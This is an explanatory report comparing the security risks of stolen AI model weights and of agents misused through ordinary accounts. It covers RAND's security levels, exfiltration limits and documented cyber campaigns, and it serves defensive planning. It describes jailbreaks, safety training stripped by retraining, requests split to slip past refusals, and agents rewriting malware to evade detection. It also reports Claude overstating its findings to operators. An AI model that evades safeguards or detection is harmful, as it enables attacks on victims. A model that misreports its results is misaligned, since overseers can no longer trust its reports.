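# Protecting AI model weights or stopping misuse of AI agents: how to divide a lab's security effort

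## What an attacker gains from stolen weights and from an ordinary account

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their most capable AI models on computers they control and sell access over the internet. Someone who wants to use one of these models for harm can get access in two ways. They can break in, copy the model and run it on their own computers, which is *weight theft*. Or they can open an account, or take over somebody else's, and use the company's service for harm, which is *account misuse*. A company has to divide its money and skilled people between stopping the two.

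### Weights, and what it takes to run them

The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are very large files of numbers called *weights*. Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that the computer processes the user's text with one layer of weights, processes the result with the next layer, and continues until it produces an answer. To train a model, the developer starts with more or less random weights and repeatedly adjusts them using a huge collection of text.

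Much of the money also goes into training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, quotes reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together, and computers to run the model. The architecture is easier to get than the computers because it is small enough for an engineer to memorise, many employees have to know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

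The computers are a bigger obstacle, though not a huge one. Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, so the nearest public guide is Kimi K3, which has about 2.8 trillion parameters. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released it in July 2026 as an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone may download. The chip maker AMD (2026) measured the files at roughly 1.56 terabytes and ran the model on a single machine with eight of its top processors. AMD only wanted to show that the model loads and answers correctly, and made no claims about speed. *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026) puts the rent for a similar machine at the cloud company DigitalOcean at about $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month. The hosting company Northflank says Moonshot recommends 64 processors or more for a service with many customers. At Dugan's price, 64 would cost about $220,000 a month. A gang that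 wants a few dozen copies working at once could manage with the single machine.

Unless thieves also steal the company's serving code, they need engineers who have run large models before and can write what is missing. People who download a published model can use code that others have written. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3, in November 2026. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists two commands, one to install standard serving software and one to start the model. Dugan notes that Kimi K3 needed a special build of the software, with parts that Moonshot itself contributed.

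### What a company keeps when it only sells access

A customer of a closed model never holds the weights. The customer sends requests to the company's machines, either through a chat window or from their own program, which identifies itself with an *API key*, a secret string the company uses to grant access to the model and bill the key's owner. So the company sees every request and can act on what it sees.

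The measures the company applies at this point are its *safeguards*. Some are built into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the weights, such as classifiers (smaller models that read requests and answers and flag or block prohibited use), checks on who is opening an account, and bans. If a problem turns up later, the company can change the model for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights and people download them more than three million times a month.

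Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do the same things with them as someone who downloads an open model. They can choose not to run the external classifiers. Refusal training takes a little more work to remove because it is part of the weights, but retraining can undo it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early experiment in which Lermen and colleagues stripped the safety training from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Kimi K3 is about 40 times as large, and retraining a model needs more memory than running it, so the price today would be higher. Even a hundredfold increase would bring it to only $20,000, less than a month's rent on the machine. Casper and colleagues expect no lasting technical fix, because a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough retraining. They think developers can at most make the process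 onerous.

Safeguards on a served model can also fail. Rescorla describes researchers who got past the refusals of several models by rewriting the forbidden request as a poem, and expects attackers and defenders to keep countering each other for the foreseeable future. But a user who finds such a trick has to use it on the company's service, where the company can see it and block it for all customers the same day.

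### Why agents make account misuse more serious

An *agent* is a model that carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Software called a wrapper sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools. To use a tool, the model outputs a specially formatted request. The wrapper runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which may then request another. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The user need not see or understand the steps in between.

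A criminal who uses a chatbot still has to do the work. A fraudster can get a persuasive letter from it but must find the victims, send the messages and deal with the replies. An intruder who gets advice on a software flaw must know enough to apply it. An agent with the right tools can do those things itself, read the error message when something fails, and try another approach. It can also run all night in many copies, so the criminal's own time and skill limit the damage much less. Rescorla reports Mozilla's finding that Anthropic's Mythos model discovered 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Mozilla had early access to the model so that it could find and repair flaws, but an attacker could run the same kind of search to find flaws to exploit.

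Agents also change what the company can see. A long task produces many requests, which give the company more to examine than a single question to a chatbot. But the tools often run on the customer's computer, and the company sees only what passes through the model.

### The two routes compared

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a self-described quick list of motives, Banerjee doubts that there is much money in stealing weights. A thief who sold public access to the stolen model would compete on price with the company that built it, which has more computers and lower costs. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, though probably less if free models are only a few months behind. The stronger motives on the list, which apply mostly to states, are removing the safeguards for purposes like mass surveillance or weapons development, and using an unreleased model to speed up one's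 own AI research. RAND, which sorts attackers into five grades by skill and resources, likewise argues that companies must plan for operations by states.

Theft also seems rare, as far as outsiders can tell. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one earlier leak of a leading model, arguably two (Meta's in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024). A competent spy service would leave no public record, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence about theft by states. By contrast, AI companies document account misuse in their own security reports. According to Bengio and colleagues, these reports show both criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in cyber operations.

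| | Stolen weights | Ordinary account |
|---|---|---|
| Likely attackers | Mostly states; perhaps a rich criminal group or an insider | Anyone, from amateurs and fraudsters to state-linked groups |
| Entry cost | A break-in or a recruited insider, then engineers and roughly $28,000 a month for one machine | A subscription or usage fees; about $750 a month pays for heavy use |
| Frequency | No publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025; one or two early leaks | Recurrent in companies' own reports |
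| Worst case | A hostile state, or everyone on the internet, has an unrestricted copy | An agent completes a serious attack before the company stops it |
| Do safeguards remain? | No, once the thief has retrained the model | Yes, though some users get round them |
| Does the company see the use? | No | Yes, the part that passes through the model |
| Can the company undo the loss? | No | It can end the access; it cannot undo harm already done |

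A company that bans an account regains control of the model, but it cannot recover files the user has already stolen or make them forget a dangerous recipe. If the weights are stolen, the company never regains control of the copy. It cannot withdraw it, patch it or learn what it is doing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that a thief could strip the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale, or that a rival country could wipe out years of technological disadvantage. A state would probably keep its copy secret, though. Banerjee points out that publishing it would harm its diplomatic relations, and that a developer can plant a secret passphrase in a model and use it to check whether a suspect service is running that model.

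Suppose a criminal group breaks into company networks and demands ransoms. It opens an account with an AI lab under a false name and gives the agent as much work as a heavy user would, which costs around $525 over three weeks at Dugan's prices for Kimi K3. The agent refuses some of the tasks, so the group rewords them or splits them into innocent-looking pieces, and some get through. In the third week, a classifier flags the pattern and the lab closes the account. The group keeps the data it stole and the programs the agent wrote, but it loses access to the agent. The lab has three weeks of records it can use to warn the victims, improve the classifier and look for other accounts run by the same people.

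With a private copy, the same group would spend about $19,000 on three weeks of the rented machine, more than thirty-five times as much as with an account, not counting the engineers and the retraining. The copy would no longer refuse requests, and the group could train it further on records of its own past break-ins. The one machine can serve at least 40 requests at a time, so a large operation would cost little more than a small one. There would be no ban in the fourth week, because nobody at the company would be monitoring the copy. The company might hear about the attacks from the victims and never connect them with its model. Almost the only thing in the company's favour is that the stolen copy would stay as it was on the day of the theft, while a customer with an account gets each new model as it comes out.

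Some cases belong to both routes. A thief who steals a customer's API key gains only the use of an account. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals took access secrets of this general kind from Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company. In *distillation*, someone uses ordinary accounts to collect a model's answers and trains another model on them, which copies some of the first model's abilities without access to its weights. US agencies accused six Chinese firms of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026). Attackers can also bypass both sets of defences through vendors with privileged access. In a second attack on Fireworks, intruders reached its development machines through an outside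 cloud provider.

### Marginal risk and displacement

The *marginal risk* of a route of attack, such as stolen weights or an ordinary account, is the harm it adds beyond what the attacker could do with the tools already available. For example, a ladder left in a yard adds quite a lot to the danger of burglary if it is the only one in the district, but hardly anything if every neighbouring yard has one, since a burglar could quickly fetch another.

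Next the caretaker fits a steel front door. Some burglars give up, and others try the kitchen windows instead. This shift from a route that has been made harder to one that hasn't is called *displacement*. Because of it, the caretaker should judge the door by how much burglaries fall across the whole building. Counting the people who tried the door and left would overstate its effect, since some of them went on to the windows.

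The marginal risk of a stolen model comes from what the thief can do with it that they could not have done with a free download or a paid account. This risk shrinks when the free models are nearly as good. Bengio and colleagues warn that if risk is always judged this way, small increases that each seem tolerable compared with the last can add up to a large one. Displacement happens between companies, since a group that loses its account with one can apply to a competitor. It also happens between weight theft and account use. A state that cannot get the weights may turn to distillation through many accounts, so a company that strengthens only its weight protection should expect more distillation traffic.

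## Estimating how exposed a lab's weights are

Before a lab decides how much more to spend on protecting its weights, it needs to know who could already steal them. Nobody can measure this directly, so the usual substitute is a scale that RAND published in 2024. It grades attackers by their resources and a lab's defences by the strongest attacker they would probably stop.

### RAND's grades

RAND grades attackers by *operational capacity* (OC1 to OC5) and defenders by *security level* (SL1 to SL5). The numbers match, so a lab at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation but not an OC4 one. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

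| Grade | Who attacks | What they put into one operation | Examples of what the lab must add to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited training, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security products |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, a log of every sensitive action, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
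| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, the lab's own staff | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but starts with access | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Leading spy agencies in their routine work | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus the resources of a state | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of the weights even during use, four independent layers |
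| 5 | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network except for the public service, extremely reliable suppliers only, eight independent layers |

RAND said in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, because some of the necessary equipment didn't exist.

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, and listed 38 *attack vectors*, which are methods that bring a thief closer to the weights. The methods fall into nine groups: running unauthorised code, stealing logins, breaking access controls, bypassing them, attacks specific to AI, tapping isolated networks or stray signals, physical entry, compromising suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. They range from guessing a password to a military takeover. The experts scored how feasible each method was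 for each grade of attacker, assuming the victim was an ordinary tech company. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers could use the method it counters. Attackers below OC4 cannot use eight of the 38 methods, so a lab that has only worried about criminals may never have considered those eight.

Someone rating a lab first has to count the copies of the weights, because one poorly protected copy can lower the lab's level. They can then ask, for each of the nine groups, which is the weakest attacker who would get through. The lab's level is one below the lowest grade among the answers, so a lab whose weights an OC3 attacker could steal by any one route is at SL2 at best. An average would mislead, since RAND stresses that strength against one group doesn't make up for weakness against another. Suppose a lab keeps its main copy of a model under SL4 conditions,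 but a research team has a second copy on a cluster where 300 employees can read the files. Any of them could take it, and insiders are OC3 attackers, so the lab can't claim SL3, however well it protects the main copy.

A grade describes the chance of stopping a single operation, but a valuable target attracts several. If a lab faced ten independent operations a year, each with a 5% chance of success, it would have about a 40% chance of losing its weights that year (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). These figures are illustrative, but RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. States also pay less for each attempt than outsiders tend to assume, because they reuse tools and access they have already paid for.

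The experts agreed closely on what SL1 and SL2 require, but disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An SL2 rating therefore rests on fairly settled opinion, while a claim to SL4 or SL5 depends on contested judgements about what states can do.

### A draft standard for SL5

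The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants leading labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Security engineers from the labs took part. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though being named doesn't imply endorsement.

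The design's outer zone is a network with no connection to the outside world, where researchers work and test code. It can span several sites connected by encrypted links. The inner zone consists of *weight enclaves*, each in a single building, which contain the machines that handle the weights. The buildings meet parts of the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified information, including shielding against stray radio signals.

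This network is for developing and training models and for using them inside the company. It is mainly meant for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research, whose most valuable model may be one that customers never use. A model sold to the public, however, has to run on machines that answer requests from the internet. RAND judged in 2024 that standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

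It makes sense, then, to rate each important model separately. Anthropic already varies its protection by model. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists controls against weight theft among the protections for Claude Opus 4.6, and describes the protections for the less capable Sonnet 4 as less extensive.

Thiergart and colleagues leave several large problems open. They don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. The chips aren't ready either. On Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the features that hide the weights from the host machine still depend partly on that machine's main processor, and chip makers' security guarantees don't cover physical attacks.

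### What the main controls stop

A spy service could bribe or blackmail anyone with access to the weights, and a hacker could take over their laptop. Cutting the number of people with access from 300 to 30 reduces the risk from insiders and from outsiders who pose as them. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. To ease the conflict, RAND proposes giving most researchers a restricted program that lets them run experiments on the model but not copy the weights.

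Two-person approval stops a lone insider or a thief with one stolen login. It fails if two people collude, or if a flaw in the approval software lets an attacker skip it. Thiergart and colleagues require it for critical operations on the protected models and also want two people present in the most sensitive rooms.

If a machine runs only programs that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, an intruder can't simply install tools for finding and packing up the weights. An attacker can still exploit a mistake in an approved program or corrupt a supplier's code before the lab signs it. Thiergart and colleagues add that an attacker might combine several permitted operations to send data out, which today's chips don't prevent. Testing and signing also take time, so the draft keeps research experiments outside the enclaves.

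Network separation removes the path from the internet to the weights. A hacker abroad then needs another way in, such as an infected device that somebody carries inside, a compromised supplier or an accomplice on the staff. Most gangs that work only online will give up at this point. States have the people and patience to continue, which is why RAND includes digital access to isolated networks among the 38 attack methods it lists.

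### Limits on outgoing data

Model files are large, so a lab can also slow a thief down by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. Stealing a one-terabyte model (10¹² bytes) over a connection of one gigabyte (10⁹ bytes) per second takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the lab limits the connection to one megabyte per second, the same theft takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

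| Limit on outgoing data | 1-terabyte model | Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 18 days |
| 32 kilobytes per second | About a year | About a year and a half |

RAND's experts argued heatedly about this control. Some called it incredibly useful and little burden on legitimate users, while others called it ineffective and very damaging to them. Rough arithmetic suggests that both could be right, for different systems. A model that writes 50 tokens (word fragments) a second, at about four bytes each, sends its user 200 bytes a second. One megabyte per second would carry 5,000 answers at once, which is plenty for many research groups. A public service with a million simultaneous answers needs 200 megabytes per second. At that rate, a terabyte could leave in less than an hour and a half.

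A public service can do better by limiting each machine's outgoing data rate separately. A machine that serves 40 users needs about 8 kilobytes per second, and at that speed a thief who controlled it would need almost four years to extract a terabyte. A thief who controlled 1,000 such machines could take a different slice of the file from each and finish in a day and a half. But the stolen data would fill each machine's connection, so customers would stop getting answers.

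The limit has to be in hardware, because an intruder who controls the software can raise a limit set there. The lab also has to monitor for intrusions, because a delay of 11.6 days does little good if it takes a year to notice one. RAND notes that most intrusions by skilled, persistent groups go undiscovered for years. A slow connection also doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk.

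The SL5 draft's limit on data transfers between enclaves would also hinder the lab's own work. Any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted disks, but computers that train one model together exchange enormous amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to train a model across several sites.

### Secrets in people's heads

Limiting outgoing data does not protect a secret that fits on one page. At one megabyte per second, three kilobytes of notes take three thousandths of a second to send, and an employee who remembers them needs no connection. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends RAND's scale to the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build and run. It lists 44 methods of attack, most of them carried over from the work on weights. The six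 new ones are approaching former employees, getting people to reveal secrets in conversation, surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from inside, reading over someone's shoulder, and corrupting training data so that a model later reveals secrets.

A lab can put its weights on a few servers and lock them up, but it can't lock up an idea that is in code, design documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. A valuable idea can also be compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The 20 experts they consulted rated several routes, including former employees, exposed passwords and tricking the staff, as feasible even for amateurs. These routes rely on human and organisational failures, so an attacker needs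 little technical skill.

The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. That is awkward for a research company, where people make progress partly by talking to each other. At the two highest levels, the measures include restricting researchers' travel and communication, and the authors expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply than it does for weights.

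A thief can use stolen weights at once, but a stolen training method is useful only to somebody with enough computers, data and engineers to apply it. A state or a rival company has those, and can use the method in every model it builds afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods were a year behind would get almost three times as much from the same computers by stealing the latest ones.

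A lab should therefore rate its know-how separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on know-how if it believes attackers mainly want the weights. That split is harder to defend if the main worry is a rival state's AI programme, because the state could make good use of either.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter for this rating. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the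 assessments without access to its internal systems.

Much of what separates SL2 from SL3 can't be seen from outside a lab, such as how many people can access the weights and whether the software lets them make a copy. An assessor without internal access has to infer these things, and could rate a lab too high as easily as too low.

Still, Anthropic's own account supports a similar conclusion. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), as Faisal describes it, the company puts sophisticated insiders out of scope for its current safeguards, along with states that use a chain of *zero-days*, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Anthropic says that no leading developer, itself included, is secure against these attackers, and that it is investing heavily to become so.

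States with novel attack chains belong in OC4 and OC5, so Anthropic isn't claiming SL4. Excluding "sophisticated" insiders also leaves the company short of SL3, because RAND puts disgruntled employees in OC3 and gives a senior member of the research team as an example. The gap is small if "sophisticated" covers only trained spies, but if it covers every engineer who could quietly misuse access they already have, much of the protection against insiders that SL3 calls for is missing.

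For planning, it seems reasonable to treat SL3 as the highest level either company has reached. At that level, a lab would probably stop a criminal gang, but it shouldn't count on stopping a capable state. Reaching a higher level would be slow. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that it would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving employees less access. These measures could also slow the development of new models.

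### The public record of thefts and leaks

As of December 2025, the public record consists of the Meta and Mistral leaks, with no confirmed theft. Meta's model appeared on the internet, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed the other leak. If a spy service stole weights and kept its copy private, there would be neither a public copy nor a confirmation, and the company might not know about the theft.

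Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the public never learned of the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about. Organisations that spent heavily on security, including US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, have also suffered serious breaches.

A small calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose an analyst starts out believing there is a 20% chance that some state has stolen a leading model, and thinks that such a theft would become public only one time in ten. After hearing of no theft, the analyst should lower the estimate only to about 18%:

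0.20 × 0.90 / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 0.18

The absence of publicly known thefts is stronger evidence about criminals than about states. A gang would probably try to sell the model, publish it or demand a ransom, so the theft might become public eight times in ten. If we again start with a 20% chance that a theft has occurred, the absence of reports lowers the estimate to about 5%. The inputs are invented, but the difference between gangs and states doesn't depend much on the exact values. The lack of reports gives a lab some reassurance about gangs but almost none about states.

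Lesser incidents can show how quickly a lab notices a problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case, made public in April 2026, in which a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained the access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip, after the path had been open for several weeks. A thief could copy a terabyte in that time, even at one megabyte per second.

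### How AI changes the cost of a break-in

RAND's grading assumes that attackers have to pay for skill. An OC3 operation means ten experienced professionals and up to $1 million, because in 2024 an attacker had to hire people to get that much expertise. AI agents can now do part of those professionals' work.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models by having them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat its small and weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network without human help in every run they completed. This network was hardened, and nobody had planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never broke in. GPT-6.2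 Astra's median cost was $168, so the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for an amateur would pay for five attempts.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were responding, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A lab at SL3 relies partly on people and programs that detect and respond to intruders, and the test didn't measure how the models would do against them. But the test does show that the technical part of an attack on a well-built network can now cost very little.

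In September 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Claude to help them break into OpenAI, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports. They did it as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. Such programmes invite outsiders to find and report flaws so that the company can fix them. An attacker who breaks into a company's systems still has more to do before copying its weights, and a lab with several independent layers of security should be able to withstand the failure of one. But the Hacktron team was far smaller than the ten professionals RAND had in mind for OC3.

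Attackers are adopting the same methods. Anyone can download free software that automates each step of an intrusion, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) says that the operators the company has observed range from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic's view of its own weight security also seems to be changing. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that hacking has no chapter or formal rating in that report, yet accounts for more of its changes than any other subject, including changes to the appendix on weight security.

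Agents help more with some of the nine groups of attack than with others. They are good at finding software flaws, using stolen logins and spotting badly configured servers. They can't carry a disk out of a building or give a gang the access to suppliers and staff that a spy service has built up over years. So a rating from 2024 or 2025 is most likely to be out of date for the purely digital groups, and a lab should test those again whenever a much stronger model appears.

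A lab can use the same agents to estimate how exposed its weights are. RAND already asks labs at SL4 to make regular automated attempts to steal their own weights. At $168 a run, a weekly attempt would cost less than $9,000 a year. A real lab's network is bigger than the institute's simulation and would cost more to test, but even at a hundred times the price, weekly attempts would cost less than $900,000 a year, which is below RAND's budget for a single OC3 operation.

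## Estimating the harm done by agents through accounts

To estimate the harm from account misuse, a lab needs to know what the attacker asked the agent to do, what the victims lost, and what the attacker would have managed without the agent. The lab has records of the requests, which it would not have if the attacker were running stolen weights. Those records contain less information about the victims' losses and none about what the attacker would have managed without the agent.

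### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found a group using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic could confirm that the group got into a handful of them.

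The operators had written software that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times carrying out several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence from the report, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

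Outside experts soon questioned how autonomous this was. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, agreed that people had built the framework and that building it was the hardest part. He also said the agent waited for a person to review its list of a target's systems before testing them.

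The figure of 80 to 90% for the agent's share of the work depends on which work is counted. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the attacks took 1,000 hours of tactical work, of which the agent did 850, and that people spent another 500 hours building the framework. The agent then did 57% of all the work. If the group reuses the framework for ten campaigns of the same size, the building time averages 50 hours per campaign, and the agent's share rises to 81%. The agent's share in a first campaign can therefore understate how much work an agent can save an attacker in later ones.

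The campaign was also less effective than some of the coverage implied. Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated its findings, claiming to have logins that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. CyberScoop's article opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations, which counts every target as a victim. If "a handful" of victims means four or five, that figure is six or seven times too high.

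Other critics doubted that the AI had added much. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the group used off-the-shelf methods that defenders could already detect. He also complained that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done just as well. Some researchers suspected a marketing tactic, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

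Klein replied that Anthropic shares indicators privately with companies and research labs that have agreements with it. There is little dispute about the methods, since Anthropic itself reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Klein argues that the campaign should be taken seriously because it would have needed a team of about ten without AI, which is the size of an OC3 operation as RAND defines it. A state can easily find ten people, so GTG-1002 probably gained labour more than ability, whereas a small gang might gain both. Easterly's question is harder to answer because it requires a comparison with the same attacks done without AI, which Anthropic's report doesn't include.

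Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model when it could use a private one that nobody else monitors. She suspected that the group wanted the US government to notice. If she is right, the case is a poor guide to how states use agents when they want to stay hidden.

### A year of banned accounts

A lab can't judge from one campaign how common such use is or whether it is getting worse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) addresses these questions by studying 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The study leaves out other banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match the user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

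Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts: the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues added the parts so that an account could stand out even when one was missing. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. For example, a criminal might have used the model to write working malware but have no known victim. If the parts had maximums of 30, 40 and 30 (invented figures) and this criminal scored 25, 30 and 0, the sum would be 55 and the product zero.

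This makes the score useful for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it doesn't measure harm. The criminal with 55 points hasn't hurt anyone yet, and two accounts with 50 points each don't do the same total damage as one with 100. A lab therefore can't calculate losses by multiplying these scores by a sum of money.

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are moving towards more dangerous uses. In the second half, users asked for less help with building attack tools and more with work inside networks they had already entered. But most of these shifts were only around 10%, and the median account used the model for 16 techniques in both halves. If many accounts were just below the line between low and medium risk, a small rise in their scores would produce a large jump in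 the share above it.

Better detection could also have produced the jump, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 600 low-risk and 400 higher-risk attackers use the service in each half-year. In the first half, the company catches 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk attackers, so 33% of the banned accounts are higher-risk. It then improves its tools for finding dangerous users and catches 160 low-risk and 200 higher-risk attackers in the second half, which raises the share to 56% even though the attackers haven't changed. The real increase is probably somewhere between zero and the reported increase, and the study's data can't narrow that range.

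Of the 832 users, 54 (6.5%) had the model help them move between machines inside a victim's network, while 69% used it to develop attack tools. The difference matters for estimating harm because someone who writes malware may never use it, while someone moving through a network already has a victim. The 54 users had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for all accounts, and moving between machines distinguished high-risk users better than any other activity.

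Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The number of techniques was no better a guide. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues explain that an agent can supply the skill its user lacks, so the risk depends more on what the user has the agent do and on the software around it.

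The way Anthropic selected the accounts may also have weakened the correlation. Anthropic would rarely have investigated unskilled users who did nothing dangerous, and it may have missed the most skilled users. With both groups missing, skill would look less important than it is. Still, a lab shouldn't assume that an account is harmless because its user seems to be an amateur.

The data come from one company, which chose the accounts, designed the score and applied it. They leave out people who prefer other models or run their own. One group can also use several accounts, so the number of accounts may not match the number of attackers.

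### Three operations disclosed in September 2026

While the study describes many users briefly, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a few operations at length, all from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic picked them because they were notable or new and says they aren't typical. A lab therefore shouldn't average them, but it can use them to see how much damage misuse of an account can cause.

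GTG-20006, an espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly governments, armed forces and drone makers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took mail records from at least eight organisations, the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware, and rewrote the malware until they no longer did. A person still chose each target.

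GTG-50014 is Anthropic's name for several criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Agents did nearly all the work. In another break-in, the criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records. In a third, they started with one stolen login token and had full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

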